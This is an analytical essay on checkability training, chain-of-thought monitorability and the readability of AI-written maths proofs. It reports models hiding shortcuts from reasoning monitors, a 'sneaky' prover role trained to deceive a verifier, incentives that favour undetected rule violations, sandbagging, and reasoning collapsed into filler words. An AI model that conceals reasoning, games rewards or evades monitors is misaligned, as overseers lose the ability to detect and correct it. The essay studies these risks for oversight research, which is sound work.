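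Redwood thought that Anthropic could have caught the largest error by looking at 100 random examples of exactly what its graders received. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 random examples include none of them is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024). For the smaller error, 100 examples would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected episode. Redwood suggested testing for such cases automatically by changing only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and checking whether the reward changes.

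Anthropic's argument that its models were safe didn't rely much on reading their chains of thought, so these errors weakened it less than they might have. Redwood therefore didn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. In the same post, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning free of such pressure. Even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done so until its later disclosure. OpenAI at least had a system for finding such grading by the time it made its statement about GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought.

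Google had the clearest evidence of harm. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The first figure alone would have made the penalty look effective. Google cited this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

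None of these episodes was checkability training. The accounts describe no deliberately weak verifier and no helpful and sneaky roles, and the developers weren't trying to make correct solutions easier to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic exposed the reasoning to graders by mistake. Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, which has little to do with teaching it to explain its steps.

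OpenAI's reassuring results about weak, accidental grading can't be carried over to using the 2024 method on a model with a hidden chain of thought. The accidental grading affected 1.5 or 8 per cent of attempts, whereas the verifier in the 2024 method scores the reasoning in every attempt, and the reward is supposed to depend heavily on that score.

### Whether the rule excludes checkability training

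The rule excludes the original form of the method but not one that grades only the shown answer, which could work like this:

1. The model reasons in a hidden chain of thought, as it does now.
2. It writes a shown answer with enough working for someone to check.
3. The training program removes the hidden text and sends only the problem and the shown answer to a small verifier.
4. The reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer is correct.

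Grading only the shown answer for checkability would comply even with OpenAI's 2026 guidelines, because no grader would ever see the hidden reasoning. Developers already reward models for the quality of their shown answers, and whether a weak model can check an answer is one more measure of quality. The rule against grading hidden reasoning is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI isn't known to have used any form of checkability training.

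The concern with this version is that rewarding the answer may still change the hidden reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including the hidden part. Suppose a model attempts a proof twice. In the first attempt, it writes in its hidden reasoning that a step may be invalid, and it acknowledges the gap in its answer. In the second, it leaves this doubt out of its reasoning and presents the step as certain. If the verifier scores the second answer higher, training will make both that answer and the reasoning that ignored the doubt more likely, even though the verifier never read the reasoning.

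Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a general argument of this kind. Baum considers an agent that gets a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose following the rule earns 4 points, breaking it earns 10, and the penalty is 20. If the monitor catches one violation in five, breaking the rule is worth 6 points on average and the agent does better by breaking it:

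10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6

If the monitor catches two in five, the average falls to 2 and following the rule earns more reward. In the first case, training can favour reasoning that treats the rule as an obstacle. A similar analysis shows how training can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its intermediate steps. This analysis of incentives shows that the pressure can exist, but not how strong it would be in a real model.

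An answer key would give some protection. In the helpful role, the 2024 reward penalises a convincing solution if its final answer is wrong, so the model can't earn more by reasoning persuasively to a wrong answer. It could still earn more by ignoring a doubtful step that happens to lead to the right answer. The protection would disappear for problems with no known answer, because a developer would have to rely on the verifier alone.

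The effect may also have a simpler cause than motivated reasoning, if a habit learned in one text carries over to the other. According to Redwood Research, researchers have already observed that training on outputs affects the chain of thought. The reviewer thought it very plausible that this had affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading had, and warned against focusing too much on preventing direct grading. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research guessed that Claude models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and suspected that accidental grading wasn't the main cause. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output, so training on the output may in effect train the thinking too.

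If that guess is right, the change is mostly in what a model writes down. It may leave out thoughts that it can manage without writing, but on a difficult task it still has to write out much of its reasoning to succeed. Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon are consistent with this. According to thezvi's summary, the model could often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it had an incentive to, but it then did worse on hard tasks. Training on shown answers might therefore harm monitoring least on long, difficult proofs, where the model most needs its chain of thought.

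All this applies to any reward on a shown answer, including the ordinary rewards for helpful and polite replies. Rejecting checkability training on these grounds alone while keeping those other rewards would be inconsistent. But checkability training could make the problem worse, because it rewards the model specifically for being convincing and, in the sneaky role, for planning a deception. In a hidden chain of thought, the model might write down which number it was going to change and why the verifier would miss it. A monitor could read that plan, at least until the habit of concealing errors in the answer spread to the reasoning.

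A developer could reduce the risk by training a separate translator model to write the visible answer. The reward for convincing the verifier would then change only the translator's weights, not those of the model that solved the problem.

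## Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the prover performed worse because it used the same text to find the answer and to justify it. They wrote that their measurement of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic", but they didn't build the separate translator they proposed.

Solving a problem and explaining the solution might conflict. Someone working on a hard problem may try three approaches, give up on two, and then check the third by a different route. All of this helps them get the right answer, but nearly all of it makes the solution harder to follow for a reader with only 45 seconds. If this conflict causes the legibility tax, a developer could avoid the tax by letting the model solve the problem in any way and tidying up the solution afterwards. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026.

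### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee train a solver for correct answers alone and then freeze it. The rest of their game concerns what happens to its solutions:

1. The solver writes a solution to a problem.
2. A translator in the faithful role reads the problem and the solution, then writes a clear proof that ends in the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right.
3. The same translator in the sneaky role also receives the correct answer, and writes a convincing proof of a different one.
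4. A small verifier learns to give high scores to proofs with correct answers and low scores to the rest, whichever role produced them.
5. A fresh copy of the translator trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

A faithful translator has to agree with the solver even when the solver is wrong, so it can't always meet the 2024 requirement that the helpful prover be right. Kim and Lee therefore needed their looser definition of completeness, which requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions. Under the 2024 definition, a single mistake by the solver, which the translator isn't allowed to fix, would make the whole system fail.

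They proved that in a game where the verifier commits to a strategy first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and both halves of checkability hold. Faithfulness follows from the reward, which ranks any proof with the solver's answer above any proof without it, however the verifier scores them. A translator that changed an answer could therefore always increase its reward by changing it back. The rest of the argument resembles the 2024 proof and depends on the same assumption, that an error-free verifier is possible.

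At equilibrium, the system is as accurate as the solver, but this is true almost by definition because it always repeats the solver's answers. The theorem doesn't help much with the hard part, which is getting a real, weak verifier to tell good proofs from bad ones.

### What the experiment measured

Kim and Lee used the same models as in their run of the ordinary game, with Llama 2 as both solver and translator. They ran eight rounds with 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other two models. The decoupled system scored 56.9 per cent on the test problems, one problem fewer than the solver alone, which scored 57.0 per cent. The ordinary game scored 22.3 per cent.

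These figures don't show that the legibility tax is gone. A translator that copied the solver's solution word for word would also have scored 57.0 per cent, without making the solution any more legible. To show that the tax is gone, an experiment has to measure legibility as well as accuracy, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that they ran no human study.

They do have some weaker evidence. The sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing proofs in round 2 than in round 1, so the verifier had become harder to fool. They also report that the faithful translator's proofs generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds, though they saw only limited improvement with an even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B. But they compared early and late proofs only informally, and it's hard to say how much the game added beyond simply telling a translator to write clearly.

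The comparison with the ordinary game probably makes decoupling look better than it is. The solver was trained for eight passes through its problems to get answers right, without a verifier, while the ordinary prover had to learn the maths and the presentation together. The decoupled system could also write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) of working before a proof of up to the same length, while the ordinary prover had to start on its proof straight away.

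A fairer comparison would use an ordinary prover that starts from the trained solver's weights and reasons privately before writing its proof. If it also scored about 57 per cent, the separate translator would be unnecessary. Kim and Lee list adding private reasoning as future work.

Their models are also small and old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and even after training it got more than 40% of these easy problems wrong. A much stronger solver would make fewer mistakes for the translator to pass on, but its solutions to harder problems could run to many pages. Rewriting those so that a weak verifier can follow them is a different task from rewriting four lines of multiplication.

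### Wrong answers with tidy explanations

The solver got about 440 of the 1,024 test problems wrong. A faithful translator keeps those wrong answers and writes a neat, step-by-step proof for each. A user who sees only the proofs is no better off than one who sees the solver's raw work, unless somebody can tell which proofs are wrong.

How much the system helps therefore depends on how often the verifier rejects wrong answers. If it accepts nine in ten correct proofs and one in ten incorrect ones, about 92 per cent of the proofs it accepts are right, up from 57 per cent. If it instead accepts four in ten incorrect proofs, the figure is only about 75 per cent. Kim and Lee plot the verifier's average scores during training, but they don't report either acceptance rate on the test problems.

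The reward matters here too, because it could teach the translator to make wrong answers persuasive. This would happen in the theoretical game, where the faithful translator gets more reward for a higher verifier score even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee point out that on those problems, both roles are rewarded for tricking the verifier.

The reward they implemented is different. For each solution, the translator writes four proofs in the faithful role. The training program rescales their verifier scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then assigns rewards as follows:

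- A proof whose answer differs from the solver's gets −2.
- A proof with the solver's answer and a score of 0 or below also gets −2.
- A proof with the solver's answer and a score above 0 gets that score if the solver is right, and minus that score if the solver is wrong.

The change of sign looks as if it should teach the translator not to argue well for bad answers. Here is what happens to four faithful proofs with rescaled scores of about 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.2:

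| Verifier score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the two least convincing proofs still get the worst reward. Other numbers would give the same result, because with four proofs a rescaled score can't go above about 1.7, so an above-average proof always gets a reward above −2.

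The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. In this example, the most convincing proof of the wrong answer comes out 0.27 ahead and becomes slightly more likely. When the solver is right, the same proof comes out 2.4 ahead. So the change of sign greatly weakens the pressure to be persuasive about wrong answers, but doesn't reverse it. (Dropping the flat penalty for low scores whenever the solver is wrong would presumably fix this.)

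The implemented reward also violates the theorem's conditions. A faithful proof with a low score gets −2, the same as an unfaithful one, although the theorem requires the faithful proof to get more. When the solver is wrong, a higher score can lower the reward. These departures may well be an improvement in practice, but the theorem describes a somewhat different game from the one Kim and Lee ran.

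A translator that corrects the solver's mistake gets −2 as well. This is a drawback of the design, because the translator has read the whole solution and may be well placed to find an error, but its task is to defend the answer it was given.

### Faithful to the answer, not to the reasoning

On the test problems, 99.8 per cent of the faithful translator's answers matched the solver's. This is easy to achieve because the translator receives the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. It is also instructed to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

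One of Kim and Lee's samples shows how the faithful translator can omit a step of the solver's reasoning. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. The solver works out 3 × 42 = 126 and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator gives yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

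The sneaky translator's proof from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126, so a reader has to do the missing sum to find out which proof is right. The sum is trivial here, and this is only one sample. But nothing in the training specifically discourages such gaps, because the verifier learns from labels that depend only on the final answer. A proof with a missing step counts as good if its answer is right.

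An answer-matching test would be even weaker for research mathematics. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that builds up a large collection of small, verified results and then writes them up as a paper. The rewriting compresses steps and adds connections between results that don't quite fit together, so *Danus* treats the paper as new mathematics, and the system sends the finished draft back to its verifier.

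One of their six case studies examined how singularities vary in families of geometric objects. The first draft got a key lemma wrong, although the verified results it was based on were correct. The verifier rejected the draft, and the system repaired it without human help. A test that only compared the theorem in the paper with the theorem the system had proved would have missed the error.

Another of their cases suggests that a correct write-up may still be hard to follow. Human experts confirmed every detail of a proof about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but found one section more complicated than necessary. One of them suggested a simpler method, and the system rewrote the section. Danus had no weak verifier to penalise the complicated version. A translator trained with Kim and Lee's game might have done better, though nobody has tried the game on anything nearly as hard.

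It may or may not matter that a proof departs from the solver's reasoning, depending on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the solver makes two errors that cancel out and so gets the right age for Shawna's father, 45, and the translator then writes a correct derivation. The proof is enough for a reader who only wants to check the answer, which is the reader Kirchner and colleagues had in mind when they defined legibility. But it would mislead a reader who wants to know whether to trust the solver with the next problem.

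### Whether the cost is inherent

Other work bears on whether checkable text has to cost accuracy, including one experiment that kept the reasoning and the justification in a single text. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, were partly inspired by the 2024 paper. They trained small open models on puzzles and measured whether the written reasoning was enough to determine the answer:

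1. Delete the final answer from the model's reasoning.
2. Ask a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer from what is left, once with the original question and once without it.
3. Count the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Training for correct answers alone made the reasoning less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks. This is further evidence, from problems quite unlike grade-school maths, that rewarding only the answer doesn't preserve the quality of the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues then added a bonus for sufficient reasoning, equal to the reward for a correct answer. Sufficiency improved, and accuracy was about the same as when only the answer was rewarded. The improvement remained when they also deleted any restatement of the question, which a model could have used to earn the bonus easily.

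This counts against the idea that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy, but sufficiency is a much weaker property than checkability. The sneaky solution that makes Shawna 15 leads clearly to 75, so it could receive the full bonus if GPT-4o mini followed the steps both times. The training did not include a sneaky role, and the reader was stronger than the model that wrote the text. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step.

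They also found that clearer reasoning can go together with higher accuracy when a model's reasoning is poor to begin with. On eight tasks where the model's reasoning had been almost useless to a reader, they first trained it on explanations that a stronger model, o3-mini, had been asked to write as if teaching a student. Accuracy levelled off at around 30 per cent without these examples and finished at roughly 50 to 63 per cent with larger numbers of them. The examples taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to explain them, so clarity alone doesn't explain the gain.

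*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) reports a contrasting result. Prolog is a logic-based programming language, and a Prolog program can set out the reasoning behind an answer in a form people can audit. Rewards based simply on running the program gave the highest accuracy, but the models learned to reason in ordinary language and write only a minimal program at the end. In the problem about Shawna's father, the extreme case would be a program that just prints 45. Richer rewards moved more of the reasoning into the program, but extra rules about its structure gave the models more opportunities to make mistakes.

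Giving a model a separate place for its checkable text doesn't guarantee that the model will put anything worth checking there. The reward has to depend on whether it does, and in the Prolog experiments adding that condition brought back a trade-off with accuracy.

These results suggest that much of the accuracy lost in 2024 was due to the design of the training rather than to legibility itself, at least on easy problems. But using a translator may partly replace that loss with other drawbacks, such as extra computing. If the translator's proof is as long as the solver's solution, the system writes twice as much text, which Leike would count as a tax of around 100 per cent. If a model writes 10,000 words of hidden reasoning and a 500-word explanation, the explanation adds only 5 per cent.

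Some correct answers may also have no explanation that a weak verifier can follow. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. A translator can't help with such answers. The developer would have to either show them without a checkable reason or withhold them, and withholding them would make the system less accurate for the user.

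### Reasoning models and the division of labour

Models that reason privately before they answer already separate solving from explaining, much as Kirchner and colleagues proposed. The table compares Kim and Lee's system with o1, as OpenAI described it in September 2024.

| | Kim and Lee's system | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text that finds the answer | Solver's solution | Hidden chain of thought |
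| Text for the reader | Translator's proof | Shown answer |
| Writer of the reader's text | A separate model | The same model |
| Link between the texts | Reward for keeping the solver's answer | Training to carry useful ideas into the answer |
| Reward for convincing a weaker verifier | Yes | None described |
| Sneaky role | Yes | None described |

The resemblance in the top half of the table doesn't show that o1 put the translator proposal into practice. A developer could have good reason to separate the two texts without caring about checkability, since users don't want to read pages of false starts. In Kim and Lee's game, pressure from the verifier makes a translator's proof checkable, if anything does. OpenAI doesn't describe any such pressure on o1's answers.

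OpenAI trained a scorer that could pick out good solutions from o1's attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths contest for school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem and 93 per cent when this "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 attempts. In this test, the scorer chose among attempts that o1 had already written, which wouldn't make any of them easier to follow.

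OpenAI also asked people to compare anonymised responses from o1-preview and the earlier GPT-4o, and they preferred o1-preview by a large margin in maths, coding and data analysis. They might have preferred its answers because they were clearer or because they were more often right. To learn whether people could check the answers, OpenAI would have had to show them correct and incorrect ones and count how many they judged correctly, as it had done for the prover a few months earlier.

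DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer, because Shao and colleagues did use a verifier's score to reward its written proofs, though the verifier wasn't a weak one.

A company that already has a reasoning model could settle more of this fairly cheaply by applying checkability training only to the answers the model shows, then measuring both the model's accuracy and how well people catch its mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

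## How checkable later models' reasoning and answers are

If people can easily check later models' work anyway, it hardly matters whether developers use checkability training. The evidence on this is patchy, and much of it answers a slightly different question. Researchers have measured, or could measure, three things:

- whether a weaker model can use a chain of thought to reach the right answer
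- whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from the chain of thought
- whether a reader can tell if the shown answer is correct

OpenAI's 2024 human study tested whether readers could judge solutions, but nearly all the later measurements concern chains of thought, which a user may not see. If a model's chain of thought admits that it took the answer 45 from a file, a weaker model could copy the answer and a monitor would catch the cheating, but a user shown only "45" would have nothing to check.

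### Finishing another model's reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) introduce a measure called transfer utility. They cut a large model's chain of thought at many points, give each opening portion to a small model, and record whether the small model then solves the problem. First-order transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts.

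Here is how two four-sentence chains of thought might score on the problem about Shawna's father, if the small model can't solve it alone:

| Share shown | Model A's latest sentence | Small model | Model B's latest sentence | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9. | Wrong | Set up the ages. | Wrong |
| 50% | Her father is five times as old. | Right | Multiply through. | Wrong |
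| 75% | 5 × 9 = 45. | Right | That works. | Wrong |
| 100% | The answer is 45. | Right | The answer is 45. | Right |

Model A scores 0.75 and model B scores 0.25, although both got the answer right in the same number of sentences. A chain of thought that opened with "The answer is 45" might score a perfect 1 without containing any reasoning. A second-order measure guards against this by scoring high when the points at which small models first succeed are spread evenly through the text, and low when they cluster in one place.

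Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought, one from each of 12 open models on each of 7,033 problems. The problems came from the datasets MATH (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LSAT (logic puzzles from the American law school admission test). Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, tried to continue the chains of thought that had led to correct answers.

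The table gives results for five of the 12 large models. Accuracy is the average over the three datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for first-order transfer utility | Average tokens on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 581 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 2,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 3,456 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 4,471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 | 593 |

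More accurate models tended to have lower first-order transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fits that description well, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 don't. Both are among the most accurate models, and their reasoning is among the most useful to a weaker model.

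The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools 36 combinations of model and dataset. The large models averaged 83 per cent on MATH and 50 per cent on GPQA, while the small models averaged about 45 per cent on MATH and 55 per cent on GPQA, perhaps because GPQA is multiple-choice and they could guess. That difference between the datasets would produce a negative correlation even if more accurate models' reasoning were no less legible. Within each dataset, the published scores give correlations of only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT. With 12 models, none is distinguishable from zero. So there is good evidence that one very accurate model reasons in a way small models can't easily use, but little evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and legibility.

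Length matters more to transfer utility than accuracy does. Longer chains of thought scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, presumably because they leave out fewer steps. People may well find longer chains harder to follow. The contractors in OpenAI's 2024 study had 45 seconds per solution, and nobody could follow 4,471 tokens from OpenReasoning-32B in that time. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people and acknowledge that legibility for people may differ.

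Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks first partly because it reveals the answer. When Roytburg and colleagues left out every portion that already stated the answer, it fell from first to sixth on MATH, second to ninth on GPQA and first to fourth on LSAT. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks, which makes it the better counterexample. GPT-OSS-120B came last on MATH and GPQA and eighth on LSAT in the same test, so its low score wasn't only due to revealing answers late.

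### Weak models as checkers

Finding a mistake in an argument is a different skill from continuing it, so Roytburg and colleagues ran a second experiment that was closer to the 2024 verifier's job. They asked small models to judge whether complete chains of thought were correct. Some of the wrong chains contained the large models' own mistakes, on problems that most of those models had failed. In others, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted an error and carried it through to the end.

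On MATH, higher transfer utility was associated with more reliable checking. With Phi-3.5-mini as the checker, transfer utility's correlation with precision (the share of flagged solutions that were wrong) was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. After adjusting for length, the correlation was still 0.84 for inserted errors but fell to 0.48 for natural ones.

The checkers also had much more trouble with some models than others. On F1, a score that combines precision with the share of errors caught, they managed 0.90 on DeepSeek-R1's inserted errors and 0.85 on its natural ones. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 0.83 and 0.47. The most accurate model in the study was thus also one whose real mistakes were hard for a weak checker to identify, which is close to the problem that the 2024 training was meant to solve. (These checkers had no training against a sneaky prover, so a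 trained verifier might have done better.)

On GPQA, transfer utility didn't predict better checking after accounting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest the reason is that the small models lacked the scientific knowledge they needed. If a chain of thought relies on a false claim about an enzyme, clear steps won't help a checker that has no information about that enzyme.

These findings don't cover the best-known commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers supply only summaries of the reasoning, and comparing a summary with a full chain of thought would reveal little about either model. OpenAI made the GPT-OSS models, so their results suggest what the hidden chains of thought of its other models might look like, but they can't establish it.

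### What OpenAI's monitorability tests measure

OpenAI can read its own models' hidden reasoning, and in December 2025 it published results from 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 test environments. The accompanying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes three kinds of evaluation:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour.
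- Process evaluations use maths and physics problems with a few known methods of solution, and test whether a monitor can find one of those methods in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can predict something about the result. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated.

A monitor's usual score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and flags 10 per cent of honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.25 for flipping a coin.

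Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that read them did far better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the downside of switching to the smaller model a "monitorability tax", using the term more narrowly than in its research earlier that year.

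More reinforcement learning didn't harm monitorability much in the two training runs OpenAI examined. For o3, monitorability rose early and then stayed fairly steady. It also rose for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, but fell considerably in the middle of training. Guan and colleagues found that these changes mostly tracked the length of the reasoning. They caution that two runs aren't many, and that larger ones could have a different effect.

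One apparent decline was a statistical artefact. The score on the test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) dropped late in o3's training, but by then the model was hardly sandbagging at all, so the monitor lost points for missing behaviour that had probably not occurred. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the correction in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which accompanied a partial release of the tests in April. OpenAI published most of the datasets and the scoring code but held back evaluations that use private or restricted data. It also added results to the system cards for o3 and several GPT-5 models, and said it would report them for future reasoning models as long as monitorability remains important to its safety strategy.

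The tests can detect serious damage. When OpenAI deliberately rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, monitorability fell sharply. Some of its chains of thought became single filler words such as "Weasel". In another run, OpenAI penalised the model only for mentioning three topics, including cheating on its reward. Just one of the 13 evaluations showed a small drop in monitorability, and the others showed none, possibly because those topics rarely came up in training.

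### A good monitoring score and a solution nobody can check

In the process evaluations, a monitor looks for the method a model used to solve maths and physics problems, so they might seem to measure whether the solutions are checkable. One question concerns a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed faster than light. The model has to use relativity to get the right answer, about 2.6 × 10⁸ metres per second, so the monitor can look for one of three accepted approaches.

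A chain of thought could pass this test by mentioning the Lorentz factor, skipping the algebra and giving the right speed, but a person checking the solution would have to do the algebra themselves. The evaluation also includes only questions that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't test whether a reader can tell a right solution from a wrong one, which was the purpose of the 2024 verifier.

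The monitor's strength is another difference. Guan and colleagues normally used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, which can fill in many missing steps itself. They consider this acceptable. In their example, a model multiplying long numbers leaves out the fact that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this can still follow. But by that standard, a model could also omit a result that GPT-5 knows and most people don't.

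This matters little for detecting misbehaviour, but it means OpenAI's encouraging results don't show whether the answers users see are easy to check.

### The olympiad proofs

The answers that OpenAI's experimental model wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are more direct evidence. Alex Wei apologised in advance for their "distinct style" in his announcement of the result, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. One reader in the forum discussion of the same name found the proofs unusually concise, with mostly incomplete sentences, and thought they resembled chains of thought OpenAI had published earlier.

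Google's system got the same score as OpenAI's, but its proofs read very differently. A commenter quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* said Google's could go into a textbook with little or no editing, while OpenAI's were like a talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. These are only readers' impressions, but they suggest that a model doesn't have to write badly to solve problems at this level.

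Wei called the proofs' style "a little atrocious" in an interview with Sequoia Capital. He said OpenAI knew how to make such proofs readable, the same way it had made ChatGPT readable. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had tried running the proofs through ChatGPT, which produced clearer versions that were still correct. The team published the originals for transparency. ChatGPT acted as a translator, but it hadn't been trained with a weak verifier. Brown didn't say how systematically anyone had checked the rewritten proofs.

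Better prose would have solved only part of the problem. Wei told Scientific American that some of the solutions were five to ten pages long. Brown, who studied maths at university, and Sheryl Hsu both said the proofs were beyond their ability to grade. OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists to grade them, and the three assigned to each proof agreed on whether it was correct. So experts could check the proofs despite the style, but some people with a good mathematical education might not have been able to check even well-written versions.

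### Correct proofs and understanding

By 2026 mathematicians were dealing with this on a much larger scale. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes the record of AI tools at explaining proofs as "decidedly mixed". Their spelling, grammar and formatting are almost flawless, but their explanations often dwell on trivial steps and rush through, or even obscure, the new and interesting ones. Anyone checking a proof needs more detail on the new steps, because mistakes are more likely there.

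Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write up a difficult argument, they tend to leave signs of the difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. If a model presents every step as equally easy, readers lose that guidance. The proof may then be hard to check in a limited time, even if it is pleasant to read and contains no deliberate deception.

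Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database, which collects open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, have dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to.

The dispute became more public in September. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The effort took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents working in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard solving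 them as a proxy for understanding. They complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly or identifying the new ideas.

This goes beyond legibility as OpenAI defined it in 2024. A reader might confirm every step of a long proof and still not understand why the theorem is true or where else the method would work. Checkability training would reward that proof if the verifier accepted it. Even if OpenAI had used the training and it had worked perfectly, it might not have addressed the medallists' main complaint.

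Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, does not share their concern. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He says communities of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs as they did the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages and is too much for any one person to absorb fully. That seems right for a few important results but is less convincing for a steady flow of proofs, since the classification took decades of work by people who already understood their own parts of it.

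### The missing study

In 2024, OpenAI tested how well people could check solutions to grade-school maths problems, but no controlled study appears to have tested this for the answers that frontier models show users.

The closest evidence comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet made public. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) says the project aims to give accurate information about what AI can do in mathematical research. In that round, experts refereed proofs from four systems for correctness and quality of exposition. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

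A third round followed in October. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, and two or three referees assessed each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and another system, ProofCouncil, solved nine.

These tests evaluate the systems, using the referees' verdicts as the standard of correctness. They can't show how often referees accept a flawed proof, because nobody has a more reliable verdict to compare theirs with. The referees are also specialists, so even if they never made a mistake, that wouldn't show that an ordinary user could check the same model's answer to a question about tax or medication.

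The referees' reports could still be useful for research on checking. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns some of the second-round proofs into a benchmark for automatic graders. One of its steps is to check whether a proof addresses the assigned problem, since a valid proof of a slightly different statement can look like a success. A similar experiment with human graders seems feasible, but it would need more proofs, because this benchmark has only 16, and 13 of them are flawed.

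### Better writing or harder problems

Ordinary training may keep answers readable enough. People prefer clear text, so developers who train on people's preferences have a reason to produce it. Google's olympiad proofs and Wei's confidence about fixing OpenAI's style support this. Tao expects AI to get considerably better at exposition if its other mathematical abilities keep improving. The unreadable solutions in OpenAI's 2024 experiment came from a model rewarded only for correctness, whereas commercial chatbots also get a good deal of other training.

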